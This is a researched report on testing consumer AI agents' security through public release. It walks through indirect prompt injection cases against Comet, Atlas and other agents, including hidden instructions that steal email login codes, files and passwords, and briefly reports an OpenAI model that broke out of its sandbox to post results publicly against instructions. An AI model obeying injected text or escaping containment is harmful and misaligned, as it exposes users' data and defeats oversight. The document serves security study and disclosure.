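# Releasing AI agents to consumers as a way of testing their security

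## What AI agents are and how they are attacked

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to act on a person's behalf, for example by opening web pages, reading and sending mail, editing files or running commands. A chatbot, by contrast, only answers in text. Since 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Perplexity and others have released agents to ordinary users, and some of these companies said at the time that an attacker might turn an agent against its user. Researchers, and in some cases attackers, then found specific ways to do this, and the companies fixed the flaws that came to light. In effect, the companies are testing the agents' security on their users. This raises the questions of how fast outsiders find flaws, how well the fixes hold, what attackers do in the meantime, and whether the companies could have done the testing before release.

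### From answering to acting

A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It can do nothing else on its own. To make an agent, a developer connects the model to ordinary software that gives it tools. When the model outputs a request in an agreed format, say to open a page or search a mailbox, the software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, which the model uses to predict its next request. This loop can run for dozens of steps. The tools often work through the user's own logged-in accounts, so a bank or mail provider may be unable to tell the agent's clicks from the user's.

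The word "agent" has no settled definition. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used products. To be included, a system had to work with little oversight, pursue a high-level goal (in practice, make at least three tool calls by itself), change things in the world, and cope with vague instructions across different tasks. The power to change things matters most for security. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from harmful output to harmful action, since an agent can open a file, fetch a password or move money before any human has looked.

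Consumers use roughly four kinds of agents. Browser agents click and type inside a web browser. Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas are browsers with a built-in agent, while Anthropic's Claude in Chrome adds an agent to a browser people already have. Desktop assistants, such as Anthropic's Claude Cowork, work with the files and applications on the user's computer. Coding agents (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Antigravity) read and change source code and run commands, often on machines that also hold passwords and access keys. Self-hosted assistants, of which OpenClaw is the best known, are installed and run by users themselves, who talk to them through a messaging app.

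### An email with instructions in it

Suppose a landlord asks her agent to summarise her unread mail. One message, from a stranger, looks like a plumber's quote, but the sender has added white text on a white background below the prices, instructing any AI assistant that reads it to forward the latest tenancy agreement to an outside address.

The agent calls its mail tool, and the software copies all twelve messages, including the invisible paragraph, into the text the model reads. That text now contains two requests, the landlord's and the stranger's. If the model follows the stranger's, it outputs a search for the agreement and then a command to forward it. The software executes both through the landlord's account, although she never opened the message or clicked on anything. To the mail provider, this looks like a customer forwarding a document. The agent then writes its summary, which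 may not mention the search or the forwarding.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker targets a user by hiding instructions in content that the user's agent will read, and the agent follows them. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with direct injection, in which the attacker is the person typing into the system. One poisoned page can affect every user whose agent retrieves it, and the instructions can be in an image or a sound recording as well as in text.

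The landlord example is invented, but OpenAI has demonstrated a similar attack on its own product. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test in which an email planted in an inbox contained instructions to resign. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, it sent a resignation letter to the chief executive instead.

### Why the model cannot reliably tell

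Older software had a similar-looking problem with SQL, the language websites use to query their databases. For years, attackers could type SQL commands into a form field and have the database run them. Programmers can now prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep commands separate from data so that the database never executes what a visitor typed. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models offer no place to apply such a fix, because they only predict the next token from the text so far. He thinks the flaw may never go away entirely, and advises designers to limit what a manipulated model can do.

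Developers try to mark the difference by labelling each stretch of text with its source, or "role": the developer's own instructions, the user, the model's private reasoning, its reply, or the output of a tool. They then train the model to follow the user's instructions and treat tool output only as information. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tests whether these labels affect how models internally represent text. The researchers put identical web text in each of the five labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Then they ran the classifier on a short conversation about gardening. It gave the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning when the labels were correct, 83% when they were removed, and 85% when the whole conversation was labelled as the user's words. The result depended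 on the style of the writing and hardly at all on the label.

That case study used one small open model, but Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in others. They also found that, across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier showed the least confusion about the source to 70% where it showed the most. This correlation could have another cause, but when they rewrote a related attack's injected text in a neutral style but kept its argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

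Training is still of some use. When a web page contained a plain injected command, most of the models in the study complied no more than 2% of the time. The worry is that they may have learned what attacks usually look like, and so will refuse only familiar ones, rather than learning to track where text came from, which would let them ignore new attacks too. According to the study, the evidence points to the first of these explanations. If that is right, a good score on known attacks is weak evidence that a model will resist new ones.

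### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

A model that obeys strangers does limited harm if it has no private data to steal and no way to send data out. Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection in 2022, gives a rule of thumb in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025): an attacker can steal data from an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside. The landlord's mailbox supplies all three, because it holds her documents, receives text from anyone, and sends mail.

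Removing any one of the three conditions prevents the theft. An agent that can't read private files has nothing worth sending, and one that reads only its owner's writing won't encounter hostile instructions, but neither is much use as an assistant. Vendors therefore usually limit the agent's ability to send data out. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, restricts outgoing network requests but does not stop injected text from reaching the model. Willison approved of it, but inferred that ChatGPT's default settings do not protect robustly against a determined data thief.

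It is hard to list every way an agent can leak data, though. Loading an image from a web address sends that address to whoever runs the site, and the address can contain stolen text. Willison records a case from May 2026 in which Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without permission. Those emails could include images from outside sites, and opening a message could send an attacker download links for the user's files.

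The trifecta covers only data theft, so it misses some other harms. The resignation letter required no stolen data, only a hostile email and a tool that could send mail. Deleting cloud files and making payments, which OpenAI lists as possible consequences, likewise require only hostile content and a tool that can carry out the action.

### Ordinary flaws in the software around the model

Agents can also have the same flaws as other software. A control panel may let anyone who connects issue commands without a password (missing authentication), or a component may mishandle a malformed file. Brodt and colleagues exclude such exploits from their account of prompt-based attacks because these exploits don't work through the model, even though they can cause the same damage.

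The distinction matters mostly for repair. Adding the missing password check closes that hole, whereas retraining a model against an injection only makes the attack less likely to succeed, and someone then has to measure how much less likely.

Attackers can also take over an agent through installed software. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) covers research in which a malicious browser extension, a small add-on program, took over the AI features of five products. An injection needs only a poisoned page, but it can get around conventional browser security. Since 1995 browsers have enforced the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading another's data. University of Washington researchers tested seven agentic browsers and found that in four of them an injected page could make the agent fetch the other site's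 data itself, according to Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026). In those four, the policy's protection depends on whether the model follows the injected instructions.

### The vocabulary of finding and fixing

Red teaming means attacking a system with its developer's consent to find its weaknesses. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks red teaming Claude Code's "auto mode", in which an automated check approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the check, and Apollo tried again, partly with attacks it had withheld. The share of attacks that the check missed fell from 12% to 7%.

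Outsiders who find a flaw without having been invited to test the product usually follow coordinated disclosure, in which they report the flaw privately to the developer and publish it after a fix or an agreed delay. A security advisory is the published notice of a flaw, its severity and its fix. Some advisories carry a number in the CVE catalogue, a public register of known software flaws. Most attacks that researchers publish are demonstrations, staged on their own accounts, rather than exploitation, which means attacks on real victims.

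The attack success rate is the number of attempts that make the agent do what the attacker wants, divided by all attempts in a given test. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test by Trajectory Labs, a firm Anthropic commissioned, which ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each, for a total of 720 attempts. None succeeded against the three Claude models tested in auto mode, while 42 of 720 (5.83%) succeeded against OpenAI's Codex with a comparable check switched on.

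Zero successes in 720 attempts is a good result, but it does not show immunity. If the attempts were independent, a true success rate of 0.4% would still produce no successes about one time in twenty. They were not independent, because each of 72 scenarios was repeated ten times, and the same calculation on 72 scenarios allows a rate of about 4%. The attacks had also been tuned against an older Claude model, whereas an adaptive attacker, who changes the attack after seeing how the defence responds, would have tuned them against the new ones. Nineteen days after Anthropic published, the researcher Johann Rehberger reported beating auto mode in three or four runs out of five. Crosley points out in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that these samples are small, and Willison (2026) agrees that the route was not classic prompt injection.

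### When a release becomes a security test

A release is a security test, whatever the developer calls it, when the developer knows that serious weaknesses probably remain, the product reaches a broad public, outsiders do much of the work of finding the weaknesses, and their findings lead to fixes.

OpenAI has publicly acknowledged security risks when launching its agents. When it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that attackers might trick users' agents in ways the company could not predict. He defended the release as a way of "learning from contact with reality", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns users not to trust ChatGPT agent*. PC Gamer reported that he advised against high-stakes uses until OpenAI had a chance to "study and improve it in the wild". Three months later, at the launch of Atlas, the company's head of information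 security listed its precautions but called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem", Fortune (2025) reported.

A public release differs from a pilot in how many people it reaches. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Anthropic gave its Chrome agent to a group of pilot users in August 2025, saying that internal testing could not reproduce how people browse. Anthropic wanted to learn about more kinds of attack before widening access. This pilot also tested the agent on users, but on a limited group. ChatGPT, by contrast, already had hundreds of millions of users when its agent launched.

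The share of flaws that outsiders find is harder to establish, because companies publish so little about their own testing. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific safety evaluations for only four of the 30 products they studied. Outsiders certainly find many flaws. Willison lists 14 AI products, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's Operator in February 2025, in which he had seen this kind of data theft demonstrated, and says vendors promptly fixed almost all such reports. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counts four research teams that broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Insiders also find flaws that outsiders have not reported. OpenAI trained a model to attack Atlas and says the model discovered strategies that had appeared in neither the company's human red teaming nor outside reports. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*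 describes training on attacks from its own automated attackers, outside red-teamers and monitoring of real use, so findings from inside and outside the company contribute to the same fixes.

All software gets tested this way, since every large program ships with undiscovered holes, but a browser maker doesn't normally ship while saying that a whole class of attack remains open and may stay so. Releasing an agent also differs from releasing a beta, an unfinished version whose users report its faults, in who is harmed. The usual fault in a beta is a crash, and the tester loses some work, knows it at once and can send a report. A fault in an agent can lose the user money or expose private documents, some of them other people's, like the tenants' details in the landlord's mailbox. The landlord wouldn't know there was anything to report, because she saw only a summary of her mail. Someone has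 to look for the flaw on purpose, and an attacker has as much reason to look as a researcher.

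## Why weaknesses remain when an agent is released

Developers attack their own agents before release and pay others to do the same, but the agents still reach users with weaknesses. A weakness may remain because nobody found it, or because the developer found it but could only make attacks on it less likely to succeed. The developer may also have chosen to release the agent with a weakness it could have fixed, if only by removing one of the agent's capabilities. More testing can uncover unknown weaknesses but won't fix ones the developer has already decided to accept.

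### Why the search never finishes

A programmer can read the code of a password check and establish that no request gets past it without a password. Nobody can rule out prompt injection this way, because the input is ordinary language and any wording might work. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) calculate in *SoK* that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000^50, or 10^250, different texts of 50 tokens (a few sentences).

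Nearly all of those texts are gibberish, so the problem is less hopeless than that number makes it look. Damianakis and Psounis argue that working injections rely on just six mechanisms. An attacker can change the instruction itself, its apparent source, how easily a check can read it, the reason given for complying, the situation the model is supposedly in, or the form its reply must take. A tester could hope to cover all six, but the list is a hypothesis that a new attack could refute. Damianakis and Psounis also sorted thousands of public attacks by mechanism. They found that widely used agent benchmarks covered only part of the known range, and that entrants in one open competition favoured mechanisms the benchmarks neglect.

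A tester would also have to vary where hostile text appears, as well as its wording. OpenAI lists emails, attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums and arbitrary web pages as places where its browser agent may encounter such text, and calls the total "effectively unbounded". Each can be combined with any task the user sets and any account the agent can reach.

### 272,000 attempts on 13 models

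*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week public competition in which 464 people searched for weaknesses in AI agents. The security company Gray Swan ran the competition, which offered $40,000 in prizes, with help from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and government AI institutes in the UK and the US.

In each of the 41 scenarios, an agent was partway through an ordinary task, such as checking a mailbox for urgent messages. The entrant wrote part of what the agent would read next, such as the body of a marketing email. To succeed, the text had to make the agent take a specified harmful action, such as marking a message about a contract deadline as read. In most scenarios, the agent's reply also had to hide the action from the user.

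The entrants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models, and 3.2% of them (8,648) succeeded. No model withstood every attack. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Entrants broke Gemini in all 37 scored scenarios and Opus in 13.

For every model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. Successes did not become rarer as the weeks went by, as they should have if the entrants had been using up a limited stock of attacks. It would be a mistake to read too much into this, though.

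Nobody repaired the models during the contest, and the organisers removed only exact duplicates, so an entrant could reword a winning text slightly and win again. One family of 63 nearly identical texts, which told the model it was inside a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The steady rate shows that persistence kept working against unrepaired models, but not that entrants kept finding new kinds of weakness.

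The conditions also favoured the attackers. Entrants could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, whereas a real attacker has to guess at both. The organisers had asked vendors to switch off the filters normally used with their models. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

The bound is less firm than that suggests, because an attack counted as successful only if the agent's reply also concealed it. Opus 4.5 took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts, about four times its headline rate, but its reply also met the judges' criteria in only 24% of those cases. An attacker who has already stolen documents may not care whether the reply mentions the theft. The test also limited each attempt to a single turn, which ruled out attacks that build up over several exchanges.

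Developers have since replaced most of these models. In July 2026 Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 5 on a follow-up benchmark of 1,130 attacks from a later Gray Swan competition with 28 new scenarios. An attacker succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15, compared with 3.1% and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By September Anthropic had described another model, Mythos 5.1, as its most robust yet on this benchmark. These are real gains, but the attacks were a fixed set that nobody had adapted to the new models.

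### What a low success rate is worth

An attacker can usually try more than once, so even a success rate of 0.5% can leave an agent vulnerable. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, regardless of how the others turn out, then at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. At p = 0.5%, this is about 63% for 200 attempts and 99.3% for 1,000. Cutting p to 0.05% means the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success, which is a serious obstacle if each attempt costs money but a minor one if each is an automated email.

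The formula can be badly wrong because real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from a Gray Swan benchmark that used especially strong attacks. Anthropic's July results include tests in which Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan built, made 200 attempts at each scenario. The table compares the formula's predictions with the test results.

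| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, follow-up benchmark (Anthropic) | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding (Anthropic) | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 13 of 40 scenarios (33%) |
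| Claude Opus 5, computer use (Anthropic) | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 1 of 14 scenarios (7%) |

In the computer-use test, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. Such differences in difficulty between scenarios are the main reason the formula gives too high an estimate. If attacks worked 1% of the time in half of all scenarios and never in the other half, the average would still be 0.5%, but 200 attempts in each scenario would break only 43% of them, and no number of attempts could break more than half. Successive attempts also tend to reword the same idea, so when one fails, the next is likely to fail too.

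An attacker who adapts also has better odds on later attempts than on the first, and one who can choose the task will choose an easy one. But Anthropic points out that outside a test, a developer may notice the repeated failures and step in.

An attack success rate can therefore fall much faster than protection improves. Between Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the share of Shade's coding attempts that succeeded fell twelvefold, from 7.03% to 0.56%, while the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded fell only from 23 to 13.

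An attacker can also search for a working attack in private, on their own account, and send out only the text that worked. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models they had originally broken, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. The 0.5% therefore applies only to the search, and a user whose agent later reads the successful text in similar circumstances is at much higher risk, though real users' circumstances will vary more than those of a rerun.

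### A weakness that developers can only reduce

Developers released agents that were vulnerable to prompt injection because they had no complete fix. David C of the National Cyber Security Centre doubts that one will come. He compares a language model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that can be tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers a language model "inherently confusable" and tells organisations to treat injection as a risk that will remain whatever product they buy.

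David C wants ordinary software to limit what a manipulated model can do, because no wording in a message can override those limits. He favours a rule that an agent reading someone's message should have no more privileges than the sender. This would have protected the landlord's tenancy agreement, since a stranger has no right to search her files. It would also have stopped the agent from looking up the agreement to answer a tenant's legitimate question. In the centre's view, then, designers can do a lot about injection, but their measures make agents less useful. Where the remaining risk is unacceptable, David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong choice.

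OpenAI came to a similar conclusion about its own browser, Atlas. Two months after launching it, the company wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that it expected to work on the problem for years. The comparison with scams implies a goal of keeping losses tolerable. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, rejects that standard, arguing that in application security "99% is a failing grade" because a motivated attacker will find the remaining 1%. The scam comparison works best for harms that can be undone, such as a fraudulent payment that a bank can refund, and less well for irreversible ones such as the leak of a medical file.

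The best evidence against pessimism comes from safeguards placed around the model. Anthropic tested its browser agent in 129 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 81 scenarios and Opus 5 in 11. With auto mode, which in this test combined a check on incoming text with a check on outgoing actions, they succeeded against Opus 4.8 in one scenario and Opus 5 in none. The product built on Opus 4.8 was therefore hard to exploit even though the model itself was easy to fool. Anthropic did not report results with only the check on incoming text, which is the protection Claude Cowork users have unless they turn on auto mode.

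### Known and released anyway

When a weakness has no complete fix, a developer can delay the release or leave out the capabilities that make the weakness dangerous. OpenAI's release of Atlas is the clearest case of a company going ahead despite knowing the risk. In the launch text, which Willison quotes, OpenAI told users that its precautions "don't eliminate every risk". The next day Dane Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer, published the statement in which he called prompt injection unsolved. He added that adversaries would "spend significant time and resources" trying to make the agent fall for it.

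Stuckey also described a safer "logged out mode", in which the agent browses without access to the user's accounts. This removes most of what an attacker would want. He recommended it whenever a task did not need those accounts, and thought logged-in use suitable mainly for narrow tasks on very trusted sites. OpenAI still let users decide whether to reduce their risk this way, which is understandable because an assistant that can't log in to anything can't do much of what people want from it.

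Stuckey described a "watch mode" for sensitive sites, in which the agent pauses if the user switches away from the tab. Willison tried it on GitHub and on a banking site, and Atlas kept working both times. He liked logged-out mode and OpenAI's plans to detect and block new attacks quickly, but thought it unfair to leave users with security decisions that few of them can make. Stuckey had compared the situation to computer viruses in the early 2000s, when people had to learn responsible habits, but Willison replied that the average user never really learned them.

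Stuckey's statement is evidence only of accepting the risk of a general kind of attack, whereas Google's Antigravity and Anthropic's Claude Cowork both reached users with specific known flaws.

### The developers' case for learning by release

OpenAI follows a policy it calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a system, learns from how people use and misuse it, and applies the lessons to the next one. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains why. The company once expected highly capable AI to arrive in a sudden jump, so it treated early systems with exaggerated caution and at first withheld its language model GPT-2. It now expects a series of gradual steps. If each system resembles the last, it argues, experience with today's systems is the best preparation for tomorrow's, and society has time to adjust. OpenAI therefore holds that "deployment aids rather than opposes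 safety", though it might confine a model to controlled settings or trusted users if the risks became unacceptable.

The argument depends on real use revealing problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example. Staff trying out a model built to work alone for long periods told it to post some results only to Slack, the company's messaging system. The model spent an hour finding a hole in the sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results publicly on GitHub. OpenAI's existing tests had not captured this kind of persistence. The company paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited access.

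This is good evidence that testing before release misses problems, but weaker evidence for releasing agents to the public, because OpenAI learned all of it from limited, monitored use by its own staff. The model also caused these failures itself, without an attacker. For prompt injection, the Gray Swan competition produced 8,648 successful attacks without exposing any customers, and OpenAI's automated attacker finds new ones in-house.

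Still, the competition offers some evidence that artificial tests mislead. Attacks succeeded less often in the coding scenarios (2.5%) than in scenarios with other tools (4.8%). Dziemian and colleagues suspect this is because they built the coding scenarios from records of real sessions but simulated much of the other scenarios. If they are right, the artificial scenarios made the agents look less secure than they are. A developer can only measure such errors by comparing tests with real use. A pilot can also supply real use, though whether it is fair to its users is a separate question.

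### Whether competition hurried the launches

A simpler and plausible explanation is that companies release agents early because their rivals do, but the public evidence for this is mostly indirect. ChatGPT agent, Anthropic's Chrome pilot and Atlas all appeared between July and October 2025, which could reflect a race or could mean that the underlying models became good enough at about the same time. Willison complained that the Atlas launch post contained little about prompt injection and that the detailed account came only a day later. This suggests where the company's attention was, but it doesn't explain why the company chose that launch date.

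Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, has argued that the company's account of iterative deployment tilts it towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Such a burden of proof would be convenient for a company under commercial pressure, but a company could also adopt it out of a sincere belief in learning by release. An internal record of a launch going ahead over a security team's objections would be much stronger evidence of commercial pressure, and neither Brundage's criticism nor the launch statements contain one.

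Competition can also encourage companies to improve security. Anthropic's July results compare Opus 5 with named rivals. The rate of successful attacks within 15 attempts was more than eight times as high for Muse Spark, the best of the rivals, as for Opus 5. A company that advertises its resistance to injection has a commercial reason to improve it, at least on the benchmarks it publishes. Anthropic, competing with OpenAI in the same few months, began its browser agent with a limited pilot, so any pressure the companies felt still left them some choice about how many people to expose.

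## How quickly flaws were found in four consumer agents

Perplexity's Comet, OpenAI's Atlas, Google's Antigravity and Anthropic's Claude Cowork were all released between July 2025 and January 2026. Outside researchers had a working attack on Comet after 16 days and on each of the others within two days. These figures are an imperfect measure of how quickly flaws are found, because some of the flaws were older than the products and people have more reason to write about a launch that goes badly than one that goes well.

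### Four clocks

It helps to measure the time from launch day to four events: an outsider's discovery of the flaw, the finder's report to the developer, the fix, and the publication of the details. A flaw counts as fixed when the attack no longer works, preferably according to the finder's own retest. Users are exposed until the fix, whoever finds the flaw, but if the details are published before then, attackers no longer have to find the flaw themselves.

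Most of the dates in the table come from the finders' own accounts. Plain numbers are days after launch, a minus sign means before launch, and an empty cell means the date is unknown.

| Product and launch | Flaw | Found | Reported | Fixed | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet, 9 July 2025 | Web page takes over the agent and reads email | 16 | 16 | 35, later found incomplete | 42 |
| Comet | Link makes the agent send out personal data | | August 2025 | | 87 |
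| Comet | Commands hidden in screenshots | 84 | | | 104 |
| Comet | Calendar invitation leaks files from the computer | | 105 | 219 | March 2026 |
| Atlas, 21 October 2025 | Hidden text in a document changes the answer | 0 | | | 0 |
| Atlas | Command disguised as a web address | | | | 3 |
| Atlas | Instructions planted in ChatGPT's memory (disputed) | | | | 6 |
| Antigravity, 18 November 2025 | Project folder installs a lasting backdoor | 1 | 1 | | 7 |
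| Antigravity | Two data leaks inherited from Windsurf | | May 2025 | | August 2025, for Windsurf |
| Antigravity | File-search tool runs an attacker's code | | | | April 2026 |
| Cowork, 12 January 2026 | Files uploaded to the attacker's account | | −79 | | 2 (by −74 for an older product) |

These numbers can't be used to rank the products, partly because "launch" meant different things. Perplexity first offered Comet only to subscribers on its most expensive plan, and made it free in October 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* announced a worldwide release to free and paying Mac users on the first day, but only paying users got agent mode, which OpenAI labelled a preview.

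### Comet: an audit, then sixteen days

Perplexity had the security firm Trail of Bits attack its Comet browser before releasing it. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes four injection techniques that could make the browser's assistant hand over private Gmail messages. The auditors wrote web pages containing fake security checks, fake system instructions and fake requests from the user. In one case, a fake request on one page authorised the agent to share personal information with a particular site, and a second page used that permission to collect the mail. Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, credits the audit with helping the company close these gaps before launch.

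Sixteen days after Comet launched, an engineer at Brave, a rival browser company, found a way to get at a user's email. Brave was building its own browsing agent and wanted to see how others had done it. Chaikin and Sahib explain in *Agentic Browser Security* that Comet passed part of a web page to its model when a user asked for a summary, without separating the page's text from the user's request.

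For the demonstration, they hid instructions in a comment on Reddit. When a user clicked the button to summarise the page, the agent looked up the user's email address in their Perplexity account, requested a one-time login code, opened Gmail to read the code, and posted the address and the code as a reply to the comment. Whoever wrote the comment could then take over the account.

Perplexity shipped a fix within two days, but Brave retested it the next day and found it incomplete. By 13 August the attack appeared to have stopped working, and Brave published how it worked a week later. Further tests then showed that Perplexity had still only partly protected Comet's users against this kind of attack, so Brave reported it again.

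Brave may have found a route that the auditors missed, or one that the fixes had only partly closed. The audit may still have been useful, since Comet might have been compromised on the first day without it. But it is a poor sign that, even after expert testing and a round of repairs, a competitor's engineer came across a related attack while comparing products.

In August the browser security company LayerX reported that a crafted link could make Comet's assistant collect personal data and send it to an attacker. According to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*, Perplexity allegedly saw "no security impact" and marked the reports as not applicable. Perplexity later told Time magazine that it had found and patched the problem independently. On 1 October Brave discovered that instructions hidden in an image could take effect when a user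 took a screenshot and asked about it. Perplexity opened Comet to everyone the same month.

### Comet after its wider release

On 22 October, 105 days after launch, the security company Zenity reported an attack that extended beyond the browser to files on the user's computer. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser*, published in March 2026, describes an ordinary-looking calendar invitation with instructions far down in its description, where few people would scroll. When the user asks Comet to accept the meeting, the agent visits the attacker's website. The site presents searching the user's files as a step in accepting the invitation. The agent opens a file of passwords, then sends them to the attacker by loading a web address that contains them. In one version, Comet displayed a warning only after sending the data.

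Zenity used two of its own Google accounts, one as attacker and one as victim. It reworded the invitation until the attack worked with many different requests, which a real attacker could also do in private. Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* describes a related attack from the same research, in which a hijacked agent used its access to a password manager to steal logins or take over the account.

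Perplexity rated the file attack as critical, but its first fix came 93 days after the report, and four days later Zenity told the company it had found a way around the fix. Zenity confirmed on 13 February 2026, 114 days after reporting the flaw, that a further patch worked. The flaw Brave reported had appeared fixed after 19 days. The slower repair was more robust because Comet's code now stops the agent from opening local files, whatever the model outputs.

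### Atlas: demonstrations on launch day

When Atlas launched on 21 October 2025, Willison wrote that he wouldn't trust any browser agent until security researchers had given it "a very thorough beating". Researchers began testing Atlas that day. One who posts as P1njc70r put barely legible grey text into a Google Doc and asked Atlas for a summary. Atlas replied "Trust No AI", as the grey text had instructed. Tangermann reports in *OpenAI’s New AI Browser Is Already Falling Victim to Prompt Injection Attacks* that the news site The Register got the same result in its own test.

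This attack was mild, since the agent only wrote the wrong words. It matters because a stranger's text overrode the user's request, which an attacker has to achieve before attempting anything worse. Rehberger told The Register that OpenAI's guardrails made exploitation harder, but that a carefully written page could still make Atlas use its tools for an attacker.

In another early demonstration, the agent did take an action. *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks* (Nolan, 2025) describes a web page whose buttons secretly copied a malicious link to the clipboard when the agent clicked them. A user who later pasted without looking could end up on a fake login page. Within three days of launch, the security company NeuralTrust had published an attack on Atlas's address bar, which accepts both web addresses and commands for the agent. *ChatGPT Atlas Browser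 Can Be Tricked by Fake URLs* (The Hacker News, 2025) reports that text disguised as an address could pass as the user's own command, and so receive more trust than text on a page.

### The disputed memory attack

The most serious and least certain claim about Atlas came from LayerX, which announced within a week of the launch what it called the first vulnerability in the browser. In the attack LayerX described, a user who is logged in to ChatGPT follows a malicious link, and the page sends ChatGPT a request that carries the user's login, which is known as cross-site request forgery. The forged request adds instructions to ChatGPT's memory, the notes it keeps about a user between chats. When the user next asks for code, ChatGPT may follow those instructions and include a line that fetches the attacker's program. Because the notes belong to the account, they would affect the user on every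 device.

OpenAI told the trade publication CSO Online that it could not reproduce the forged request, did not believe Atlas was vulnerable to it, and had seen no evidence of anyone trying it on real users. LayerX withheld the technical details, which is responsible if the flaw is real, but outsiders can't settle the dispute without them.

Even by LayerX's account, the flaw was in ChatGPT and affected people using any browser. LayerX considered Atlas users especially exposed because Atlas logs them in to ChatGPT by default and did little to block phishing pages, the fake sites that trick people into giving up passwords or installing something harmful. In LayerX's test, Atlas let through 97 of 103 real malicious pages, or 94%, while Microsoft's Edge let through 47% of attacks and Google's Chrome 53%. LayerX claimed that Atlas users were "up to 90% more vulnerable", but its figures show that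 Atlas let through about twice as many attacks as Edge and 1.8 times as many as Chrome. If the test was fair, this was a gap in ordinary browser security that OpenAI could have measured before launch without new research into prompt injection.

### What OpenAI found later, and the end of Atlas

On 22 December OpenAI disclosed that its automated attacker had found a new class of injection, and that OpenAI had already given all Atlas users a model trained to resist it. The attacker proposed an injection, ran it against a simulated copy of the agent, read the agent's private reasoning, and revised the attack before trying again. Outsiders cannot see that reasoning, which gives OpenAI an advantage over them. Even so, the discovery came up to two months after Atlas's public release, and Atlas was presumably open to such attacks in the meantime.

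OpenAI shut Atlas down on 9 August 2026, less than ten months after launching it. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* describes the closure as moving its agent features into ChatGPT and Codex, and does not give security as the reason. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) attributes it to OpenAI cutting side projects to catch up with Anthropic. MacTrast's *OpenAI Shutting Down Its ChatGPT Atlas Browser* quotes the announcement, in which OpenAI credited lessons from users who "took a leap of faith on a new browser".

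The browser inside ChatGPT, which replaced Atlas, can do more than Atlas could at launch. OpenAI stated on its help page then that agent mode could not download files, but it now lists downloads among the new browser's features. Some of what OpenAI learned about prompt injection from Atlas should carry over, since it trains the models behind both products against known attacks. But nobody outside the company could attack the new features before they shipped, so the time taken to find flaws in them has to be counted from their release.

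### Antigravity: one day

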